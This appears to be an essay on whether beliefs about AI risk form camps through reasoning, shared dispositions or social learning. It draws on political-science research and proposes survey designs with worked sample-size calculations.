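Differences in trust can polarize people who are all trying to be accurate. Two people might each give a claim a 50 percent chance of being true before a scientist says it is true. One thinks the scientist is right two times in three and raises their estimate to 67 percent. The other thinks the scientist is wrong two times in three, perhaps because of who funds the research, and lowers theirs to 33 percent. After three such reports from separate scientists whom they trust or distrust to the same degree, their estimates are 89 and 11 percent. People who follow the subject closely hear more reports, so the best-informed people could end up furthest apart even if none of them wants a particular answer.

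*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) reports three studies that used the standard design but adjusted for what people already believed about the facts. Political identity still had a direct effect on how people judged the information, but this effect was no stronger among more sophisticated people. Sophistication instead strengthened the effect of prior factual beliefs.

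Another approach is to calculate how far people should change their minds. In *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020), Americans judged the probability that each of 16 political claims was true. After each judgment they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew would be correct two times in three. Someone who gave a claim an 80 percent chance and then saw TRUE should move to 89 percent, whichever party the claim favours. In two studies, the first with 501 people, better analytic thinkers gave updated estimates closer to the calculated ones. There was little evidence that better analytic thinkers were more biased towards their own party.

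This task was simpler than judging a real argument because the researchers told people how reliable the information was. In a dispute about AI, people often disagree about how reliable a source is. *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication* (Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres, 2023) gives a broader reason for caution. It found that basic science knowledge was the most consistent predictor of people's beliefs across a wide range of scientific issues.

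So beliefs about AI risk could still form packages based on values or groups, even though the subject is factual. If two intelligent, well-read camps moved further apart, that would not show that either was reasoning in bad faith. The sceptics and the concerned participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' project started from different assumptions about how quickly the world changes, and that alone could lead them to read the same news differently.

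### Camps without parties

A political party has to win elections, so it may combine positions just to hold a coalition of voters together. An AI risk camp doesn't need a majority of voters to persuade a government or a company, and it gains little by adopting an unrelated position to please another group. We should therefore expect fewer purely strategic combinations among AI risk beliefs than in a party platform.

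But packages of beliefs can form without parties. In Noel's account, American writers had joined economic liberalism to civil rights by the 1950s, decades before the parties fully divided that way. Opponents of nuclear power also linked their cause to different issues over time. Pollock and colleagues quote the sociologist Allan Mazur, who compared the controversy to a surfer riding one national issue after another, first radioactive fallout, then the environment, then energy. Campaigners against dangerous AI could similarly attach themselves to other causes, such as job losses, and gain allies with quite different beliefs about extinction.

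AI risk camps also have organizations, funders and forums, which can serve some of the functions of a political party. Fellowships choose which young researchers to support, and forums draw attention to certain essays. The foundation that funded Rosenberg and colleagues' project also recommended some of its concerned participants. This shows how a few institutions can bring like-minded people together, though it doesn't show that funders want people to hold a particular package of beliefs.

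People may not need to think of themselves as members of a camp to adopt its views. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* suggests that few people define themselves by an ideological group, but that they have ties to particular people, who happen to share politically significant values. An engineer could similarly pick up a view of AI risk from colleagues without having heard of "doomers" or "dismissers".

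Findings about placement knowledge, or knowing where each side stands, are harder to transfer to AI risk because it has no parties. Placement knowledge is easy to measure in politics because the Democrats and Republicans have leaders, platforms and recorded votes. AI risk camps have no official positions, and observers disagree on how many camps there are. If a person can't say where "the worriers" stand on the date of AGI, they may not know the camp's view, or the camp may not have one.

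### Who joins a camp

Americans hear about the parties even if they have no interest in politics. Until recently, few people would have come across an online forum about AI alignment unless they were already drawn to the subject. Members of an AI risk camp may therefore agree because similar people joined, not because they learned from one another.

Selection can also create or hide correlations. Imagine eight people, one for each combination of accepting or rejecting three premises. Accepting one premise does not predict accepting another. If a forum attracts only the four people who accept at least two premises, three quarters of its members accept each premise, compared with half of the original group, although nobody has persuaded anyone. Within the forum, any two premises correlate at −.33, because a member who rejects one must accept both others.

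A survey that compares two opposed camps has the reverse problem, because it inflates the correlations between premises. If a researcher recruits only people who accept all three premises and people who reject all three, each premise predicts the others perfectly. A more realistic case still produces a large correlation. Suppose agreement with each of three unrelated premises follows a bell curve, and a researcher adds up each person's scores and recruits the most worried and least worried tenths of the population. The premises would correlate at about .43 in that sample. A project that deliberately brings together sceptics and worriers can show where they disagree, but not that the general population holds these beliefs in packages.

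If people who change their minds leave their camp and stop posting on the forum, the remaining members will look more consistent and stable than the full group would have. Field warns of a similar bias in his survey, since experts who were already interested in AI safety may have been more likely to respond, and sceptics less likely.

Self-selection happens in politics too, as when voters join the Republicans because of their views on abortion. The difference is one of degree, but it matters because political scientists can survey a whole electorate, including people who belong to no party, and can follow the same people for years. AI risk camps are also recent, so they have had less time to change positions, which would show whether their members follow. Political researchers have several party reversals to study, such as the one on free trade.

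In Macy and colleagues' experiment, the first ten people to answer strongly influenced which side each party took. An AI risk camp that began with a few dozen people could similarly owe part of its set of beliefs to its founders' particular interests. That would be an accident like those in the experiment, although the founders' successors have had far more time than Macy's participants to argue about the result.

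### Knowing the arguments and belonging to the camp

In politics, knowing what a side thinks is easy to separate from belonging to it. Most Democrats who know where Republicans stand on taxes don't want to join them, and Turney could compare people who agreed with their own party to people who disagreed with it. Knowledge of AI risk arguments is harder to separate from membership, because people usually learn terms like "instrumental convergence" from others who are worried about AI.

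Someone worried about AI might answer that this is true of any specialized field. Field quotes Roman Yampolskiy's point that an AI researcher is not necessarily an expert in AI safety, just as a software developer is not necessarily an expert in computer security. On this view, sceptics know less because they have not studied the problem. But a sceptic could reply that people who know the vocabulary of astrology also tend to believe in it, and that this is not evidence for astrology.

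Nuclear power shows how hard it is to tell whether experts' views come from the evidence or from who enters the field and who employs them. The experts who knew most about reactors almost all considered them fairly safe. They may have learned this from the evidence. But people who thought reactors were dangerous had a reason not to become nuclear engineers, and those who did become engineers depended on the industry for their living. The same ambiguity exists in AI safety, although there the people with specialized knowledge are more worried than others.

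People can understand a set of views without adopting it. The sceptics in Rosenberg and colleagues' project could summarize the case for concern about AI well but remained sceptical, much as Groenendyk's "pragmatists" knew their group's norms but departed from them.

### Forecasts that come true or fail

Some forecasts about AI get a definite answer within a few years, such as whether a system will reach a given score on a test by a given date. Political opinions, such as whether a country should have higher taxes, can rarely be checked this way. A mistaken set of beliefs about AI should therefore be harder to maintain than a mistaken set of political opinions.

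The rules of probability determine how much pressure. Suppose a person gives equal weight to two views of AI. One implies a 60 percent chance that AI will be able to do a certain job by 2030, and the other implies a 20 percent chance. If 2030 passes and AI cannot do the job, the weight on the first view should fall from 50 percent to

(.50 × .40) ÷ (.50 × .40 + .50 × .80) = 33 percent.

The person should then revise other beliefs that depend on the first view. But if both views gave the job the same chance, the failure is no reason to revise any other belief. Someone who was wrong about the date of a new capability might reasonably keep the same opinion about how hard alignment is, so a camp member who leaves p(doom) unchanged after a bad forecast is not necessarily being stubborn.

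Answers to near-term questions may therefore do little to bring the camps together. In Rosenberg and colleagues' project, even one of the best questions that would usually be settled by 2030 was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The sceptics and the concerned participants gave similar probabilities of highly capable AI by 2100, so they might not disagree about which test a system will pass next year.

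Politics also shows that factual disputes can continue after evidence seems to settle them. Tappin and colleagues list several factual questions on which more sophisticated American partisans disagree more, including whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. After the American invasion, a long search found no stockpiles, yet some people did not accept that this settled the matter. Forecasting projects reduce this problem by writing down in advance what will count as an answer.

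Specialists and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament were about equally accurate on the questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but accuracy scores don't measure whether people who were wrong revised their related beliefs. The clearest example of revision is the three concerned participants who lowered their estimates of catastrophe because governments and the public had begun to respond. All three were on the same side of the dispute, so their example can't show whether people in opposed camps respond equally well to being wrong.

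### AI disputants as elites

The most useful similarity is between political elites and people who argue about AI risk. Coppock and Green describe Converse's elites as elected officials and party activists. AI safety researchers, laboratory staff and prominent sceptics likewise think about one subject constantly and have to defend their opinions in public. Converse's findings about people who barely follow politics should not be applied to these groups. A researcher who has written ten essays on alignment is unlikely to answer a question about it at random, though a member of the public might.

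Coppock and Green suggest that elites stay consistent because other people correct them. If so, an online forum is well suited to keeping its members consistent. Someone who posts an early date for AGI and a low p(doom) can expect a reply asking how the two fit together. The poster might answer with a good argument, adjust one of the estimates, or stop mentioning the combination.

The gap between elites and the public is also likely to be similar in AI and politics. Pollock and colleagues mention an opponent of nuclear power who reviewed the experts' dispute about its costs and then complained that activists' basic arguments had not yet reached the public. People immersed in a controversy tend to overestimate how much of it others have heard. Members of the public may have firm views on AI without having heard of the debate about instrumental convergence.

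The climate research applies less well to AI risk worldviews because its participants were ordinary Americans, not climate scientists. Kahan and colleagues reason that a person's belief about climate change has almost no effect on the climate but can have a large effect on friendships. For ordinary people, agreeing with their peers is therefore safer than being right. An oil refinery worker in Oklahoma City who expressed anxiety about the climate might be shunned by co-workers, as might an English professor in Boston who called the scientific consensus a hoax.

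An engineer at an AI laboratory, by contrast, has a reason to be careful, because wrongly thinking a system is safe could affect what the company releases. But the engineer's colleagues, friends and employer may all share one view of the risk, so the engineer may also have more to lose by disagreeing. The same is true of a safety researcher whose salary comes from a foundation that is worried about AI. Expertise increases both the pressure to be accurate and the pressure to agree, and research on the general public cannot show which is stronger.

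### Where a belief came from and whether it is true

Even if researchers showed that most members of an AI risk camp learned their beliefs from friends, the beliefs could still be true. Most people believe that the Earth is billions of years old because they learned it from a teacher or a book, and few have tested the claim themselves. They are right, and they have good reason to trust the teacher, because the claim ultimately comes from people who dated rocks.

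Knowing the values behind someone's beliefs does not tell us which of those beliefs are correct. In Kahan and colleagues' theory, egalitarian communitarians are inclined to worry about both climate change and nuclear power because they are suspicious of industry. The same suspicion therefore brings them closer to most climate scientists but further from most nuclear engineers.

The origin of a belief can still affect how confident its holder should be. If a person discovers that they would have adopted a belief whether or not it was true, they lose the support they thought they had for it. Someone who accepted a premise because it was popular on the first forum they joined should return to the confidence the arguments justify, which may be higher or lower than before. They should not conclude that the premise is false, because the accident that led them to it is not evidence for or against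 it.

Social learning also makes a group's agreement weaker evidence. Suppose a claim starts with a 50 percent chance of being true, and three researchers, each right two times in three, study it separately and all conclude that it is true. The probability rises to 89 percent. If one researcher studies it and the others repeat the conclusion, the probability rises only to 67 percent, however many people repeat it. To judge a camp's agreement, an outsider therefore needs to know how many of its members worked through the premises themselves. The same is true for sceptics who learned from their colleagues that the risk was not worth studying.

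## Political science tests adapted to AI risk camps

Researchers could adapt several tests from political science to learn how many members of an AI risk camp worked through its premises themselves. No published study seems to have run any of the tests below in full on beliefs about AI risk. The closest is a survey described in AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, which asked people what they believed and what they thought their community believed.

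### Pairs of statements with and without a logical link

Correlations among AI risk beliefs are hard to interpret partly because camps tend to take positions on statements that also support one another. A researcher could separate these two influences by choosing pairs of statements that differ in whether one statement is a good reason to accept the other, and in whether a known camp takes a position on both. This gives four kinds of pair. The correlations in this table are invented, and show roughly what each explanation predicts if it is the only one that applies.

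| Kind of pair | Reasoning | Disposition | Social learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linked, with a camp position on both | .50 | .30 | .50 |
| Linked, without a camp position on both | .50 | .30 | .10 |
| Not linked, with a camp position on both | .10 | .30 | .50 |
| Not linked, without a camp position on both | .10 | .30 | .10 |

The lowest figure is .10 instead of zero because some people tend to agree with any statement. The disposition in the table is general gloom, and the prediction assumes all the statements are equally gloomy.

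Two statements in Field's survey, that future AIs will be tools without goals and that we can always turn them off, are a linked pair on which sceptics have a recognizable position. For a linked pair that no camp has adopted, a researcher could ask whether AIs misbehave more in languages that are rare in their training data, and whether safety testers should hire more translators. For a pair that is neither linked nor adopted by a camp, the researcher could ask whether AI will make city traffic worse, and whether it will lead fewer children to learn a musical instrument. A pessimist might agree with both, but there seems to be no other reason to connect them.

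The most useful pairs are logically unrelated beliefs on which a camp takes a position. One candidate pair is the belief that AIs may be moral patients and the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Safety researchers in Field's survey were more inclined than academics to accept the first and reject the second, but whether an AI deserves moral concern does not depend on whether it is dangerous. Across the whole sample, opinions on moral patients had little relation to the other beliefs, which looks like evidence against social learning.

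Only about seven of the roughly 85 people in Field's sample who rated the statements were safety researchers. If the two opinions were unrelated within each group, the difference in average ratings between safety researchers and everyone else would produce a correlation of about −.10. If safety researchers had made up half the sample and each group's averages had stayed the same, the correlation would be about −.25. A camp pattern could therefore easily go unnoticed in Field's sample.

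This pair may also have an indirect logical link, because someone who expects AIs to have goals of their own might conclude both that AI welfare matters and that AIs are dangerous. A researcher should therefore also ask about goals and check whether the correlation remains among people who agree about them. People from each camp may disagree about which statements support which, so they should help sort the pairs before anyone sees the results. The pairs should leave out p(doom), because it correlates with its premises by arithmetic.

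Vague wording would also spoil the comparison. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* describes polls by a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings. One poll asked whether the AI safety community neglects non-human suffering. People who agreed seemed to compare the community's attention to the issue with the amount of suffering at stake, while those who disagreed seemed to compare it with how much most people care, so two people with identical beliefs could have given opposite answers. The polls also could not distinguish neutral respondents from unsure ones. A "don't know" option would help with this.

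Reasoning would be a poor explanation if linked pairs of statements without a camp position correlated no more strongly than unlinked ones. Social learning would be a poor explanation if whether a camp had a position on both statements made no difference to the correlation. Uncorrelated opinions about traffic and music lessons would count against general gloom, but not against a narrower disposition such as reluctance to trust theoretical arguments, since neither statement depends on much theory.

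A strong correlation in the unlinked camp pairs would still not prove that members learned these beliefs from the camp, because people who already held both may have been more likely to join.

### How many people the comparisons need

If two beliefs correlate at .30 in a sample of 111 people, the size of Field's survey, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true correlation runs from about .12 to .46. With ten people it runs from −.41 to .78, and with seven from −.59 to .86. A survey that includes only seven or ten members of a camp can therefore show almost nothing about how strongly their beliefs correlate.

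To calculate these intervals, first convert the correlation r to

z = ½ × ln((1 + r) ÷ (1 − r)).

The standard error of z is 1 ÷ √(n − 3), where n is the number of people. For a correlation of .30, z is .31, and with 111 people its standard error is .096. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction and converting back gives .12 and .46.

Comparing two groups takes more people. Suppose two beliefs correlate at .50 among people in a camp and .20 among everyone else. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5 percent significance level, a researcher needs

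n = 2 × ((1.96 + .84) ÷ (.549 − .203))² + 3,

or about 134 people in each group. The numbers .549 and .203 are the two correlations converted to z. If the same people answer two different pairs of statements, about 134 people in total are enough, provided that their answers to one pair are unrelated to their answers to the other.

This assumes that the questions measure each belief without error. If each question has a reliability of .50, the observed correlations will be .25 and .10, and the researcher will need about 656 people in each group. Averaging four equally good questions about each belief would reduce that to about 232. Writing more questions may be easier than finding more people, especially in a field as small as AI safety.

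Adding statements is not a substitute for adding people either. Ten statements form 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent evidence, since one badly worded statement would affect nine of them.

Field received replies from about a tenth of the people he emailed, so finding 134 people for each of two groups could take nearly 2,700 emails. AE Studio recruited about 125 alignment researchers, mainly by posting on two online forums. That is nearly enough for one group, but the sample probably overrepresents people who read those forums and may have learned their camp's positions there.

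### Knowing what a camp believes and why

A survey could test whether people know where each AI risk camp stands. It could ask respondents for their own view on each premise, then for each camp's view, and then why the camp combines those positions. Since the camps have no official platforms, the researcher would have to define the correct answer, perhaps as the average view of each camp's members. Respondents would pass if they placed the camps correctly relative to each other.

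Guessing is a serious problem because someone who places two camps at random on a seven-point scale has a 43 percent chance of ordering them correctly. Requiring the correct order in two separate interviews, as Freeder and colleagues did, lowers that chance to 18 percent.

People may also assume that their own camp agrees with them, and so appear to know its position. Freeder and colleagues worried that this could create a false link between knowing where the parties stand and holding stable opinions. They measured the two in different interviews of a British survey and still found the link, although people's knowledge of party positions was surprisingly unstable.

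AE Studio's survey provides some evidence that alignment researchers do not only project their own views onto their community. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports that in the spring of 2024, alignment researchers rated statements that began "I think" and then predicted how their community would rate them. They accurately predicted which lines of research their colleagues considered promising, but wrongly thought that the community generally expected AGI within five years. If they had only projected their own views, their average prediction would have matched the community's average view.

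AE Studio asked about 250 effective altruists similar questions about their own community. But neither group had to describe an opposing camp's beliefs, so the survey does not measure whether they knew which positions each side holds. AE Studio has released the anonymized answers, so other researchers could check whether people who predicted their community's views well also had more tightly connected beliefs.

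Coders would measure whether people know why a camp combines its positions by reading their explanations without knowing the respondents' views or camps. Field's survey included an open question about the top misconception about catastrophic risk, and some of the answers show what coders would look for. One expert wrote only that AIs can be turned off if they behave badly, which gives a position but no reason for it. Another argued that intelligence and autonomy are separate, and that current language models have no motives of their own. A coder could count that as an explanation, although the expert might have learned it from other sceptics.

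The main obstacle follows from Converse's point that people can hardly know why two positions go together without knowing that they do. This table shows invented results for 300 people. The last two columns give the correlation between two premises that we would expect in each group, one column if social learning were responsible and the other if reasoning were.

| Knows the camp's positions | Can explain them | People | Social learning | Reasoning |
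|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 120 | .10 | .10 |
| Yes | No | 100 | .45 | .15 |
| Yes | Yes | 75 | .45 | .45 |
| No | Yes | 5 | too few to tell | too few to tell |

Ideally, the researcher would compare people who know only the reasons with people who know neither the reasons nor the positions, but this is useless with five people in one of the groups. The researcher can still compare people who know only the positions with people who can also explain them. With samples of 100 and 75, however, the researcher would have only about a 57 percent chance of detecting the difference between .15 and .45. People who can explain a camp's positions have probably also spent longer in it, so the difference might reflect their experience instead of their reasoning.

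An experiment could supply the missing group by recruiting people who are new to the debate and randomly giving them a list of a camp's positions without arguments, the arguments without any mention of a camp, both, or neither. If the arguments alone made participants' beliefs more strongly correlated, that would show that people can acquire the camp's set of positions by reasoning. If only the list had this effect, that would be evidence against the reasoning explanation. Neither result would show how existing members of the camp acquired their beliefs.

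In the survey version, social learning would be a weak explanation if people who did not know where the camps stood had beliefs as closely correlated as everyone else's. A disposition should connect beliefs even among people who know nothing about the camps, so a correlation near zero in that group would count against it. Reasoning would be less plausible if, among people who knew the camps' positions, those who could explain them had beliefs no more closely correlated than those who could not. Like the original research on parties, the survey could not show whether people learned a camp's positions before or after adopting them.

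### Knowing a camp's norm and holding it

Researchers could also adapt the coordination game that Groenendyk and colleagues ran with American liberals and conservatives. Members of a camp would predict how the others would react to a public statement that, for example, AGI is at least 50 years away, and would win a prize for matching the most common answer. Researchers would then compare the camp's norm with what each member believed.

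The $2 prize in the American study might not interest an engineer at an AI company. AE Studio recruited people by offering to donate $40 to charity for each eligible participant. A researcher could offer a similar donation for each correct match, which would reward accuracy as well as participation.

It may be enough to ask what other members believe, without mentioning approval. When Groenendyk and colleagues tried this, the answers correlated with those to the original questions at between .76 and .89, depending on the issue, and led to the same conclusions. AE Studio asked this simpler kind of question. Alignment researchers' mistake about the date of AGI resembles what psychologists call pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members think. Perhaps they made it because people who expected AGI soon wrote about it more often. Most researchers had not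 adopted the early date they attributed to their colleagues, which is some evidence against conformity on that question.

The result would also depend on whom the researcher counted as a member. CaML asked a panel of 14 researchers and readers of an effective altruism forum whether, at the margin, work on "s-risks" from AI (risks of suffering on an enormous scale) was more important than work on existential risks. On a scale from −5 to 5, the panel averaged 1.2 and the forum readers averaged −1.2. A commenter pointed out that roughly half the panel worked on animal welfare, digital minds or extreme suffering. The panel's answers also varied so much that the 95 percent interval for their average runs from about −0.6 to 3.0. The researcher should decide who belongs to a camp before collecting data, to avoid choosing members who give a convenient answer.

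Cases where members knowingly disagree with their camp would be especially informative. Suppose a member of a worried camp thinks that AGI is 50 years away and knows that other members disagree. If reasoning holds the member's beliefs together, they should also disagree with the camp on questions that depend on when AGI arrives, such as whether governments have time to prepare. If a disposition holds them together, the member's disagreements should all lean in the same direction, even on unrelated questions. For example, a hopeful member might also expect alignment to be easier than the camp does. If members mostly copy the camp, their disagreements should have no logical or emotional pattern.

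If members' departures from their camp's views followed no logical pattern, that would be evidence against reasoning as the explanation. Departures in both hopeful and gloomy directions would be evidence against general gloom. Social learning would be less plausible if members' own beliefs were more closely linked to one another than the norms they perceived. In the American study, the perceived norms were more closely linked.

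Researchers could also test for conformity by asking some members about norms first and others about their own beliefs first. In the American study, the order of the questions changed answers by about a quarter of a standard deviation. A researcher would need about 250 people for each question order, or 500 in each camp, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that small. That is four times the number of alignment researchers AE Studio recruited.

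To separate pressure to agree from trust in the camp's judgement, the researcher could tell a random half of the participants that their names would appear beside their answers. Pressure should matter more when other people can see who disagrees. But even a clear effect would not show where the norm came from, since the camp's earlier members may have adopted it after reasoning about the issue.

### Countries, professions and periods

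In the 99-nation study, Malka and colleagues calculated the same correlations within each nation and examined where they were positive or negative. Researchers could do the same with premises of AI risk. If the connection between two premises depends only on an argument, it should appear wherever people understand and accept that argument. If it depends on a disposition, the same trait should predict both beliefs in every country. If people learn it from a camp, the connection should be strongest where the camp is active and among people who follow the debate.

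Such a study would have to be large. For each pair of opinions that Malka and colleagues examined, the standard deviation of the correlations across nations was between about .05 and .08. With 100 people per country, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about .10, even if the true correlation were the same everywhere. The surveys they used averaged 1,423 people, which reduces the variation due to chance to about .03.

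Researchers should also compare norms across countries, because the same camp label might not stand for the same beliefs. Groenendyk and colleagues found that on all 16 issues, American liberals agreed less about their side's norms than British left-wingers did, and the difference was statistically significant on ten. If AI risk beliefs were less closely linked in one country, the reason could be that the local camp had no clear position, rather than that its members reasoned differently.

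If people in different countries shared the relevant assumptions but held different packages of beliefs, that would count against reasoning as the explanation for the packages. A trait that predicted opposite beliefs in different countries would count against a dispositional explanation, much as the need for security did in research on economic opinions. Social learning would be an unlikely explanation if the same package appeared among people who had no contact with any camp. Such people may be hard to find among AI researchers, who often read the same papers and forums wherever they live. Similar packages in Britain and India would therefore be weak evidence that people there had reached them independently.

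Comparisons of professions have a similar problem, because people choose their work partly based on what they already believe. A fellowship for safety researchers could address this by surveying all its applicants before making decisions, and again a year later. Applicants who narrowly won a place and those who narrowly missed one should have started with similar beliefs. If the fellows' beliefs became more like the camp's package and the others' did not, the fellowship probably caused the change. This comparison would be better at ruling out selection than at distinguishing reasoning from social learning, since the fellows might have changed their beliefs because they heard better arguments. A single fellowship would also have few applicants near the cutoff, so researchers would need to combine several years or programmes.

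Researchers could ask the same people AE Studio's questions before and after a prominent member of their camp changed position. If other members adopted the new position without hearing a new argument, this would be evidence against reasoning as the explanation for their beliefs. If they ignored it, social learning would be a weaker explanation. New evidence could change the minds of the prominent member and the others at the same time, so researchers would also have to ask what evidence each member had seen.

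Old writings could show when people first combined two positions. A researcher could record each writer's position on every premise from papers, books and forum posts, and note when someone first argued from one premise to another. If many writers held both positions before anyone published an argument connecting them, reasoning would be less likely to have produced the combination. If several writers combined the positions without having read one another, they cannot have copied each other, but they might have followed the same argument or shared a disposition. A researcher could seldom tell which, because writers rarely leave a good record of their temperament.

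The earliest surviving example may not be the first, because people might have combined the positions in conversations, private messages or posts they later deleted. An argument might also have persuaded people long before it appeared in print. Citations would help show who had read whom, but writers do not cite everything that influences them.

A language model could make it practical to search thousands of texts. Field used Claude to extract objections from interviews, then based his survey statements on them. But a model that has learned which AI risk beliefs usually go together might attribute all of them to a writer who stated only some. This would make the beliefs appear to have gone together earlier and more consistently than they did. People should therefore check a random sample of the model's work against the original texts, especially the earliest ones.
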